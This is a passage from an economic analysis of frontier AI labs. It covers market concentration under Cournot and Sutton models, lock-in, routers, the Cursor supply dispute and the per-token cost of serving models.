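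Automated research could make leads longer. A lab can use a new model in its own research before selling it, so that the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the one after that. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower. If both need 12 months for each big improvement, the lead stays at four months. If AI cuts the leader's time to eight months and the follower still needs 12, the lead grows to eight months after one improvement and 12 after two.

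This works only if the leader keeps most of the benefit. Labs sell their models to everyone, including their rivals' engineers, and distillation lets rivals copy some of the models' abilities. If the follower also needs only eight months, its lag shrinks from four months to about two and a half, because it makes the same progress faster. Widely shared research tools would leave each lab less time to recover its costs.

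Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on whether AI speeds up its research. In October 2026 the lab reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview published on 29 November. Both could be true if research is getting harder and AI is offsetting the added difficulty, but then AI would keep the lab on its old trend without lengthening its lead. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend, the lab credited more computing power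 and organisational investment. If that is how labs get ahead, the number that can keep charging a premium depends on how many can afford the spending.

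## The case that heavy fixed costs leave a few profitable sellers

The hypothetical lab that sold at serving cost recovered none of the $1 billion it had spent on research and training, so it could not have paid for its next model. Suppose five labs with equally good models are in that position. Investors who expect the next model to sell at serving cost too have good reason to stop funding them, and a lab that releases nothing new loses its customers within months. The remaining labs then have fewer competitors and can spread training costs over more customers. Labs keep dropping out until those left can charge enough to pay for new models.

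Fierce price competition leaves fewer labs, though a sponsor that funds models for reasons other than profit from selling them can delay this. If two labs with identical models are willing to cut prices all the way to serving cost, neither can recover its training costs while the other is selling. Once one gives up, the other can raise its price until customers would switch to the next-best model. People who make the fixed-cost case usually expect three or four survivors instead of one, because a handful of sellers may not push prices down to cost.

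### What a few sellers can charge

In 1838 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described a market in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price settles wherever buyers will take the total. His model leads to a simple rule:

(p − c)/p = s/e

Here p is the price, c is a firm's cost of producing one more unit, s is its share of total output, and e is the market's price elasticity, the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1 per cent. The left side is the firm's gross margin.

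The rule follows from each firm's decision about how much to sell. A firm that sells an extra unit earns the price p but lowers the price of everything else it sells. A 1 per cent increase in the market's total output cuts the price by 1/e per cent, so each unit the firm adds reduces its revenue from existing sales by p × s/e. The firm therefore expands until p − p × s/e equals c. A firm with a large share stops sooner because the price cut applies to more existing sales.

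The table applies the rule to sellers with equal costs, assuming serving costs $1 per unit and e is 1.5. The last column is the gross profit a seller could spend on research and training.

| Number of equal sellers | Price | Gross margin | Gross profit per $1 spent on serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | 67% | $2.00 |
| 2 | $1.50 | 33% | $0.50 |
| 3 | $1.29 | 22% | $0.29 |
| 4 | $1.20 | 17% | $0.20 |
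| 10 | $1.07 | 7% | $0.07 |

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), which applies the equal-firms version of Cournot's model to AI, also finds that most of the change happens as a market goes from one seller to a small group, and very little as it goes from ten sellers to 25.

Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending shows that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing for customers, or $1.52 on research and training for every dollar spent serving customers. According to the last column of the table, only a seller with no competitors could afford that. If e were 0.5, three equal sellers would each have a 67 per cent margin and could afford it too. So the number of labs that can survive depends heavily on how much more AI people buy when it gets cheaper.

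Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that use was rising faster than computing costs were falling, so total spending kept growing. If cheaper tokens were the only cause, the price elasticity of demand, e, would be above 1, and three equal sellers would have margins below 33 per cent. But models also improved, which increases use at any price, so e could be lower.

Under Cournot competition, a modest difference in costs can produce a much larger difference in profits. Suppose one of three firms cuts its serving cost from $1.00 to $0.80 while its rivals stay at $1.00. The price falls from $1.29 to $1.20. The cheaper firm takes half the output at a margin of 33 per cent, and each rival takes a quarter at 17 per cent. The cheaper firm's gross profit more than doubles, while each rival's falls by about 40 per cent, leaving the cheaper firm with four times the gross profit of each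 rival. If all three must spend the same amount on research, the rivals may no longer earn enough to cover it. Labs' serving costs differ, partly because some companies design their own chips.

### Why a growing market may not attract more sellers

Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on frontier models, e is 1.5, and each seller must spend $5 billion a year on research and training. Three equal sellers each make a gross profit of $7.4 billion and keep $2.4 billion after research and training. If a fourth joined, each seller's gross profit would be about $4.3 billion, less than the $5 billion it must spend, so the fourth stays out and the other three remain profitable.

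If the market grew to $400 billion and research still cost $5 billion, there would be room for seven sellers. The economist John Sutton argued that in some industries the number of sellers doesn't grow with the market, because firms respond to a larger market by spending more on quality.

Suppose that raising its research budget by 10 per cent gives a lab a better model and 5 per cent more gross profit. A lab with a gross profit of $10 billion would gain $500 million, so it pays to keep raising the budget until it reaches $5 billion, when another 10 per cent would cost $500 million. If the market grows and the lab's gross profit reaches $40 billion, the most profitable budget rises to $20 billion. A $400 billion market in which every seller must spend $20 billion can still support only three sellers.

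Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in *Natural Oligopolies* (1983) that the number of sellers can stay small no matter how many buyers there are. Suppose competition between two leading labs has brought their price down to $2.40 per million tokens, and even the least demanding customers think the leaders' models are worth 60 cents more than a third lab's. The third lab has to charge less than $1.80 to win any customers. If serving costs it $2, it loses money on every sale, and more customers add to the loss.

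This result holds only if a better product costs more to develop but not much more to produce. If the third lab's model costs 50 cents to serve, the lab can sell it at $1.50 and make a profit. In AI, weaker models are often smaller and cheaper to run. Anthropic charges 80 times as much for Fable 5.2's output as for Haiku 5.5's, and the costs probably differ widely too. Shaked and Sutton's argument therefore supports there being only a few sellers at the frontier, with room below them for cheaper models.

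In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton tested his theory on food and drink industries in six countries. In industries that advertised little, larger markets could support many small producers. Where firms competed through advertising, as in breakfast cereals and soft drinks, a few firms held much of the market even in the largest countries. Advertising, like research, is a fixed cost that makes buyers value a product more.

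Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, made a similar case for AI. They pointed to high training costs, very low costs of running a finished model, and scarce talent, data and computing power. They also thought one company could develop several models more cheaply than separate companies could develop one each. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several, but expected intense competition among less capable ones. They argued that Luke Sernau's claim that Google and OpenAI had no moat was wrong for the most advanced models.

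Korinek and Vipra (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown about 3.1-fold a year. The published version, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), describes fierce competition among the leading labs, but also economies of scale that may lead to greater concentration. Business spending on models fits both descriptions. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), three labs had almost 90 per cent of that spending by the end of 2025, with Anthropic at 40 per cent, OpenAI at 27 and Google at 21, but OpenAI had lost its lead. The figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

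Sutton's argument also requires research budgets to keep up with sales, and Anthropic's have not done so lately. In 2025 it spent about 90 per cent of revenue on computing for research alone. In the third quarter of 2026 its entire computing and infrastructure bill, including the cost of serving customers, was 58 per cent of revenue, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). If research keeps shrinking relative to sales, the market will have room for more labs. But Anthropic's sales may have grown faster than it planned, and its research budget could catch up.

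### Amodei's forecast of three or four firms

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026) that he expects AI to end up like cloud computing, with "three, maybe four" large providers, because entry takes a great deal of money and expertise. He argued that someone who put $100 billion into a new competitor would be betting that it could do everything the existing firms do, and that its entry would then reduce the margins it had hoped to earn. He cited Cournot's model as the reason he doesn't expect profits to fall to zero.

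He also thinks models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He said Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different types of coding and have different styles. Such differences would let labs charge more than Cournot's rule predicts, because the rule assumes identical products.

The margins Amodei gave in the interview are illustrations, and he said they were not Anthropic's own figures. He put the gross margin on inference at "more than 50%". In his main example, a firm buys $100 billion of computing a year and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. Its gross margin is 67 per cent, and it has $50 billion left after paying for the other half, which it uses for training. A second example has a margin of 75 per cent. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic in 2025, taken from press reports, is 40 per cent.

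Cournot competition alone would give three equal firms Amodei's 67 per cent margin only if e were 0.5, meaning that a 1 per cent price cut raised sales by half a per cent. If e were 1.5, the same $50 billion spent on serving would bring in about $64 billion, which is $36 billion less than the firms' computing bill. For the firms to be as profitable as Amodei describes, either customers must care little about price or the differences between models must add a lot to the margin.

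Patel objected that there were already three leading firms and none was making a profit. Amodei answered that each model makes money, but the next one costs far more to train. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train last year, and this year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. The model has made a profit of $2 billion, but the lab also spends $10 billion this year training its successor, so the company loses $7 billion for the year. Amodei expects labs to become profitable once training budgets grow more slowly, which must happen eventually because computing can't keep growing threefold a year in an economy that grows much more slowly.

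Patel then argued that a lab's margin depends on how good the alternatives are, so labs would have to keep improving their models forever to make money. Amodei replied that high entry costs would be enough to keep the number of firms small. But those costs are enough only if they recur, because if progress stopped, a competitor would need to match the leaders just once.

Amodei accepted one argument against his forecast. If AI models learn to build new models, that ability could spread through the economy and leave nobody with a lasting advantage. He thinks that would make the whole economy a commodity business, and he expects it only long after AI systems can match the work of human geniuses.

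### Why limited capacity might keep prices up

Firms in Cournot's model choose quantities, but AI companies set prices, as firms do in Bertrand's model. *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (David Kreps and José Scheinkman, 1983) models two firms that first decide how much capacity to build and then, knowing each other's capacity, set prices. Under certain assumptions, they end up with the same output and price as in Cournot's model.

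A firm whose machines are full gains nothing by undercutting, and in this model firms choose to build no more than they can sell at a profitable price. Suppose two providers sell equivalent AI models, and buyers will pay $10 per million tokens, minus 10 cents for every trillion tokens on sale each month. Capacity costs $1 per million tokens, paid in advance, and running it costs nothing more. In Cournot's model, each provider builds enough capacity for 30 trillion tokens a month, and the tokens sell at $4 per million.

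With that capacity in place, a provider that cuts its price to $3.90 still sells only 30 trillion tokens, so its monthly revenue falls by $3 million. If it raises its price to $5, buyers want only 50 trillion tokens in total. Its rival sells 30 trillion of them, leaving it with 20 trillion, and its revenue falls from $120 million to $100 million. Neither provider therefore changes its price. Each builds capacity for fewer than 45 trillion tokens because it foresees that if both built that much, the price would be $1 and neither would make a profit.

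Kreps and Scheinkman's result depends partly on who gets the cheaper tokens when there aren't enough for everyone. They assumed that the buyers who value them most are served first. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1986 that if the cheaper supply goes to buyers at random, undercutting is more profitable, and firms tend to build more and charge less.

Spare capacity would undo the argument more directly, because sellers with idle machines can cut prices at little cost. But capacity was scarce in 2026. In April Axios reported that the industry wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand, although the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. 钛媒体 reports that Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion of short-term capacity that cost far more than its long-term contracts. Anthropic probably wouldn't have bought it if cheaper machines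 had been available.

The shortage may not last. Labs have to order capacity years before they know how much they can sell, and Anthropic alone has made $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If demand falls short, labs will have to pay for much of that capacity anyway. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Hardware owners outside the leading labs can't run closed models, but they could sell open-weight ones.

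A lab can move machines between research and selling tokens, so its capacity is more flexible than a factory's. This can either support prices or push them down. In Amodei's account, a lab that overestimates demand ends up with more machines for research. It can train a stronger model on them instead of selling tokens cheaply, at least while it has the cash to pay for them. But a lab can also move machines from research to serving customers. Suppose each provider in the example has enough research machines to serve another 30 trillion tokens a month. A provider that cuts its price from $4 to $3.90 could then serve up to 60 trillion tokens and raise its monthly revenue from $120 million to $234 million. The $4 price then holds only if providers value the research more than the extra sales, and a lab that is short of money or losing customers fast might not.

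### How high the barrier is

Meta, which used to give its Llama models away, now sells access to a closed model, Muse Spark, so the number of large sellers can grow. But according to Epoch AI, Meta was already one of the five labs with the most computing power in late 2025, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Its entry shows that a company with enormous resources can join the frontier labs, but it is little evidence that others can. In March 2026 Brookings still didn't consider Meta or xAI significant in the market for business customers. Apple could have afforded to build its own frontier model but chose to use Google's.

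On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that training a frontier model takes less computing than many people thought. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, each took fewer than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California and New York use that number in their laws to identify frontier models.

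Training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs surprisingly little. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the training would take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. At the growth rate Korinek and Vipra estimated, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $3 billion in 2026. Most of Anthropic's models seem to have cost far less than that.

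Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more computing. Other labs may also need more computing for the same result. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

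The larger cost is finding out how to train a model that well. Anthropic's $4.1 billion of research computing in 2025 would have paid for nearly 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a lab could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. But he considers computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it to run experiments, generate training data, and do reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

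*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45. The Chinese lab Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025, about 9 per cent of Anthropic's annual rate. By this formula, Z.ai would progress about a third as fast as Anthropic if it had the same number of equally good researchers.

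Chinese labs have stayed only a few months behind the frontier, though they should be falling steadily further behind if heavy fixed costs were the only factor. Distillation and published research probably explain much of the difference, since both make it easier to follow the leaders but don't help any lab to lead.

Followers haven't recovered their costs either. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and expenses of $312 million in that half-year, while MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million in the first nine months of 2025. Companies like these can hold down the leaders' prices without making a profit, as long as investors keep funding them.

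## The case that profit will go to applications, clouds and chip makers

If competition holds the labs' prices down, the companies that supply them or build on their models can gain. For example, an application might charge a user $20 a month and spend $8 on tokens. If the token price halves, the application saves $4 a month, which it keeps unless its own competitors force it to charge less. Profit tends to go to the company in the chain that the others would find hardest to replace.

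Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, think the labs are the easiest to replace. Customers can switch labs by changing a setting, while the labs' suppliers are close to monopolies. TSMC's most advanced production lines are the main bottleneck. AI chips took 9 per cent of those lines' output in 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 60 per cent for 2026 and 90 per cent for 2027. Nvidia and the big clouds hold long contracts for that output, which a newcomer couldn't match quickly.

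Garicano and Saa-Requejo also expect large profits for firms that reorganise work around AI. Their example is a tax authority looking for fraud. Existing models can cross-check declarations and pick out odd ones, but officials must legally justify every adverse decision and defend it on appeal. A stronger model would help only slightly, so the authority has little reason to pay much more for one.

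### What happened to earlier infrastructure owners

*Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapur in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, compares AI with six industries that needed heavy investment: railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and airlines. Only cloud computing and chip manufacturing kept good profits.

American railways earned about 15 per cent a year on their capital up to 1860, when demand exceeded capacity. Then capacity caught up, competition reduced margins and many companies went bankrupt. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* reports that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, but owners still struggled to pay their debts. Railways charged by weight and distance, so an Iowa farmer who could now sell grain in Chicago kept most of the benefit.

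Telecoms companies had a faster boom and bust. In the late 1990s, fibre capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Online shops, streaming services and software companies then built their businesses on the cheap fibre.

Narayanan and Kapur think the economics of infrastructure explain these losses. Infrastructure is expensive to build, each extra unit costs little, and customers see little difference between sellers. AI models share those features, and they lack the local monopolies that protected some railways, because a lab can serve customers anywhere.

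Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton, gives more weight to regulation. Regulators eventually capped what railways and electricity companies could charge. These companies also couldn't see which customers were doing best, and would have struggled to enter their customers' businesses. Companies selling AI face none of these limits. A cloud provider can see which applications use the most tokens, and Microsoft and Google already sell their own applications. If Kshirsagar is right, the railways' losses are a poor guide to AI profits unless governments regulate AI prices too.

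He also expects the clouds to dominate the labs they fund, as with Microsoft and OpenAI or Amazon and Anthropic. That is less convincing for Anthropic, which sells its models through all three big clouds and can use competition among them to bargain for better terms.

Another difference is that railway track stayed useful for decades, while Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. A crash might therefore leave little cheap capacity for newcomers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that in 2026 rents were rising even for Nvidia's older Hopper chips. This shows that old chips keep their value in a shortage, but nobody has yet seen what they would sell for in a glut.

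Evans prefers to compare AI with mobile data. Most of the cost of fibre was digging the trenches, whereas mobile networks, like AI providers, must buy more equipment as traffic grows. Mobile traffic has risen by several orders of magnitude in 20 years and the industry takes in about $1 trillion a year, but its share prices have stayed flat. Companies further up the chain captured the value. Even a near-monopoly such as TSMC may capture only a modest share. Its net income last year was $53 billion, less than half of Apple's.

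Evans warns that analogies can't predict what will happen. He can imagine a future in which two or three models have enormous pricing power, and another in which models resemble databases and the profit is in what people build on them. He thinks current conditions point towards the second unless something changes, such as one lab pulling far ahead.

Narayanan and Kapur also calculate that at a net margin of 5 per cent, AI companies would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in five years. This overstates the revenue needed, because net profit is what remains after a company has deducted depreciation on its data centres. Sales would still have to cover $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion of investment a year, plus power, staff and research.

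### Selling products instead of tokens

Narayanan and Kapur don't conclude that the labs will fail. Business software companies have kept gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades, largely because their customers find it hard to leave. A lab can try to do the same by selling finished products. OpenAI has long earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT, while in early 2026 Anthropic still earned most of its revenue from developers who paid for direct access to its models.

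Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are one such product. A company that adopts one decides what the agent may read and change, and builds it into the automated systems that test and release software, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* points out. To switch agents, the company has to repeat that work and give another supplier access to its code.

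An assistant also gives better answers once it has stored a company's documents, past conversations and custom instructions than a new one would. But much of the most valuable company data is in systems run by Salesforce, Workday and SAP, which makes it harder for customers to leave those firms than to leave the labs.

Leaving could become harder still if agents work like members of staff. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is an early attempt at such an agent. An agent that had worked with every team would have a lot of unwritten knowledge about how the company operates. Narayanan and Kapur think a company might be unable to replace the agent unless it could transfer that knowledge to a new one.

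Microsoft and Google can also bundle AI with software that customers already buy. When Copilot comes with Microsoft 365, or Gemini with Google Workspace, the assistant seems free, so a separate one from a lab looks expensive. A firm that dropped the bundled assistant might also have to change its email and document software.

OpenAI and Anthropic lack such bundles, but they can reach users through other companies' software. *The Price of Entry to the Frontier* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Salesforce made Claude the default model in Slack and in its software for building agents. Employees who use Slack don't choose the model, so Anthropic's position there depends on Salesforce's preferences rather than theirs.

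Contracts can add to the cost of switching providers, since a customer that has prepaid for a year of use loses money if it leaves early. Some users also grow attached to a particular model. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after people who liked its manner objected to losing it.

Lock-in doesn't guarantee a profit, though, because sellers that can overcharge existing customers also compete harder for new ones. Economists call this pattern "invest then harvest", and *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies it to AI. If leaving would later cost a customer $100,000, two equally good labs would each offer nearly that much in discounts to win the customer, leaving the winner with almost no extra profit.

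Lock-in is most profitable for a company that can sign up customers more cheaply than its rivals, as Microsoft can with firms that already use its software. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that clouds and their partner labs are pricing low now to win business customers before models become commodities. Switching costs would then keep those customers even when better alternatives appeared.

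### Competing with their own customers

A lab that sells products often competes with the applications that buy its tokens. Cursor, a coding application, ran largely on Anthropic's models when Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. According to Brookings, by March 2026 Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools and together held more than 70 per cent of it.

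Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build a competing product without its approval. Brookings interprets this ban as covering applications as well as rival models. In 2025 Anthropic cut off the coding application Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy it. An application maker therefore risks losing its supplier if it does well in a market the supplier wants.

Brookings doubts that cutting off an application's access to a model will work while the application can buy a comparable one elsewhere. Even if all the American labs refused to supply it, the application could still turn to Chinese open-weight models.

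Cursor became a test of this in 2026. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November because, it said, Elon Musk's companies had broken its terms before.

In *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, Constantin (2026) thought OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed because Cursor already offered SpaceX's own Grok 4.5. Tunguz reports that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. Anthropic gave Cursor more capacity on the day of the announcement.

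OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it agreed to keep supplying the application, now called Grok Build. The new agreement has stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI may therefore have come back because it got better terms, not because it needed the sales. Cursor was also unusually well protected, since few applications have a parent company with its own frontier lab.

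### Switching suppliers out of sight

Applications can also put pressure on labs by using a router, which is software that chooses a model for each request, without their users noticing. If the application that spends $8 a month on tokens for each user sends half the work to an open-weight model at a tenth of the price, its bill falls to $4.40. The user still pays $20, but the lab loses half its revenue from that user.

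Evans describes an extreme version in which dozens of routers auction every task live among hundreds of low-margin providers. He and colleagues report that weekly volume on OpenRouter, an existing router, rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Some of that growth came from agents, which use far more tokens per task, so the figures don't show how many customers have left the labs.

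*The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) proposes independent quality grades so that buyers could trade inference as they trade electricity, with forward contracts and changing daily prices. It assumes that models will keep differing in strengths and price. If every model were identical, customers could buy the cheapest and would have little need for a router. Routers do best when models differ enough to make choosing between them worthwhile, but not so much that one lab is irreplaceable.

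A lab could also keep routers from using its best models by selling them only inside its own application. Narayanan and Kapur cite a prediction by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that labs will let their sales to developers decline to protect their own, more profitable products. But a lab that did this would give up sales to every other application, and rivals would probably take them.

### How hard is it to leave?

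An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that gives the model its tools, permissions and instructions. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that when Cursor became Grok Build, it kept the harness that had made it popular. Its users can change models without changing harness, so their habits and settings tie them to the application more than to any lab.

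Harnesses may be replaceable too. *GENESIS* (2026), a system of agents that develops and tests 6G mobile network software, keeps its instructions in plain-language text files. Replacing the underlying agent mostly means connecting the new one to the same files, and several agent makers are adopting shared conventions for such files. But *GENESIS* was built to make this replacement easy. A company that has spent a year adapting its work to one supplier's product may have much more to redo.

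AI can do some of that work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents will be able to convert data and test connections to a new system, so the labour of moving will no longer be enough to lock customers in. To keep customers, suppliers would then need something that can't be exported, such as an active network of other users. This threatens Salesforce and SAP as much as the labs. If applications become as easy to replace as models, much of the profit will go to customers as lower prices, rather than to application companies or labs.

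The labs' hold on businesses still looks weak. *Contested Ground* (2025), a report on competition in generative AI, found businesses using several providers at once, probably because earlier software had locked them in. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic still has to become so embedded in its customers' work that leaving is almost impossible. The strongest ties today seem to be bundles and company records, which mostly belong to established software companies.

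Regulation might not stop those ties from tightening. Under American antitrust law, even a monopolist may often refuse to supply a competitor. Brookings favours a ban on unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one. Congress imposed such a rule on railways in 1887, according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure*, but Kshirsagar notes that it took nearly two decades to have much effect. The European Union's cloud rules help customers leave a provider, but Constantin points out that they don't protect customers whose provider drops them.

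Portability rules would let a company take its agent's memory, settings and records to a competitor. Some platforms might gain by offering this voluntarily, because developers will build less for a platform if they fear it will raise its fees once they depend on it. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) models this problem and finds that portability can raise the platform's profit if developers' extra work is worth more to the platform than the bargaining power it gives up and the cost of running the scheme.

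## What a million tokens cost to produce, and why some providers pay less

Whoever ends up with the profit, nobody can sell tokens below serving cost for long. A single division gives that cost:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ millions of tokens it produces per hour

The electricity part uses the same output:

electricity cost per million tokens = (power × cooling overhead × price per kilowatt-hour) ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

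Cooling overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by what the computers alone use.

Suppose an AI chip costs $3 an hour in total, draws 2 kilowatts including cooling, and produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour. A million tokens then cost $0.83. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs $0.16 an hour, or $0.04 per million tokens, about 5 per cent of the total. The other $2.84 an hour would have to fall about 18-fold before electricity made up half the cost.

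The figures for real chips are similar. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that in July 2026 a large cloud company paid $1.73 an hour to own and run a B200, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and $2.31 for the newer GB300. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis runs its tests on more than 1,000 chips, which draw about 2 megawatts in total, or roughly 2 kilowatts each. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity is about 9 per cent of the B200's hourly cost and 7 per cent of the GB300's.

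*Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar estimate for the A800, an older Nvidia chip. It puts the cost at $0.78 an hour, made up of 64 cents of depreciation, 8 cents of electricity and 6 cents of maintenance. Electricity is therefore about 10 per cent of the total, even at the high price the paper assumes, about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. Including the rest of the server, the network and the staff, which the estimate leaves out, would make that share smaller.

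Cheap power is a modest advantage. A provider that pays 4 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 12 saves 16 cents an hour on a GB300, or 7 per cent of the chip's hourly cost. Keeping the chip busy 90 per cent of the time instead of 80 would cut the cost of each hour of use by 11 per cent. For the cost of AI to converge to the cost of energy, as Altman forecasts, hardware would have to fall to less than a tenth of its current cost while the price of electricity stayed the same.

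### Why sharing a chip makes tokens cheap

The number of tokens a chip produces in an hour varies far more than its hourly cost. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) explains why with a model based on how chips work. To produce each token, a chip fetches the language model's parameters from memory and does arithmetic with them. Fetching takes the same time for one user as for a hundred, while the arithmetic grows with every user. Providers therefore process many users' requests in a batch, so that they share one fetch.

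For example, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, which fill 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second from memory, so fetching them all takes 4.8 thousandths of a second. The arithmetic for one token takes only 16 millionths of a second, so with a single user the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99 per cent of the time. The table applies Erdil's simplest formula to a chip that rents for $2 an hour.

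| Users served at once | Speed for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 tokens a second | $2.69 |
| 10 | 206 tokens a second | $0.27 |
| 100 | 206 tokens a second | $0.027 |
| 303 | 206 tokens a second | $0.009 |
| 606 | 103 tokens a second | $0.009 |

Up to 303 users, each extra user adds almost no cost and doesn't slow the others down. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are full, so adding users makes everyone wait longer and no longer lowers the cost per token. Actual costs are much higher than those in the table, because chips don't reach their advertised speeds and the formula leaves out long conversations and communication between chips. In 2024 the host Fireworks charged 20 cents per million tokens for this model, at about 400 tokens a second.

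Large models are split across many chips, which have to exchange results several times for every layer. Those exchanges limit how fast anyone can serve a large model. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the top speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. If a model with 8 billion parameters can reach 400 tokens a second, one with 70 billion should reach about 135 and one with 405 billion about 56. These figures roughly matched the speeds hosts offered at the time.

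The exchanges also take longer when the batch is bigger, so a provider that wants to answer faster has to serve fewer people at once. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) compares cheap, slow service to a metro bus and "fast mode" to a race car. On GB300 chips, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* measured a cost of 5 cents per million tokens with about 690 requests running at once, and 67 cents with about 23.

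Very fast service can cost dollars per million tokens. At 200 tokens a second per user, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between $1.41 and $5.92 per million tokens, depending on the chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*. On long agent sessions, none of the four chips with results could reach that speed. Anthropic charges double for faster responses from Fable 5.2, and this therefore reflects a real extra cost, though outsiders can't tell whether the cost also doubles.

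Outsiders estimating what a closed model costs to serve have to assume a batch size, because only the provider knows the real one. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) calculates costs for models on a chip that rents for $2.50 an hour and assumes a batch of 64. If the true batch were 128, the cost per token would be half the paper's estimate.

### Long prompts, large models and stored text

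A chip reads a whole prompt in one pass, so all the prompt's tokens share a single fetch of the model's weights from memory, even with only one user. Erdil estimates that a chip uses at least half of its arithmetic capacity while reading but only about 17 per cent while writing Llama 3 70B's output, which makes input about a third as expensive as output. Across the cases he considers, output costs three to five times as much as input. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for new input, which is at the top of that range.

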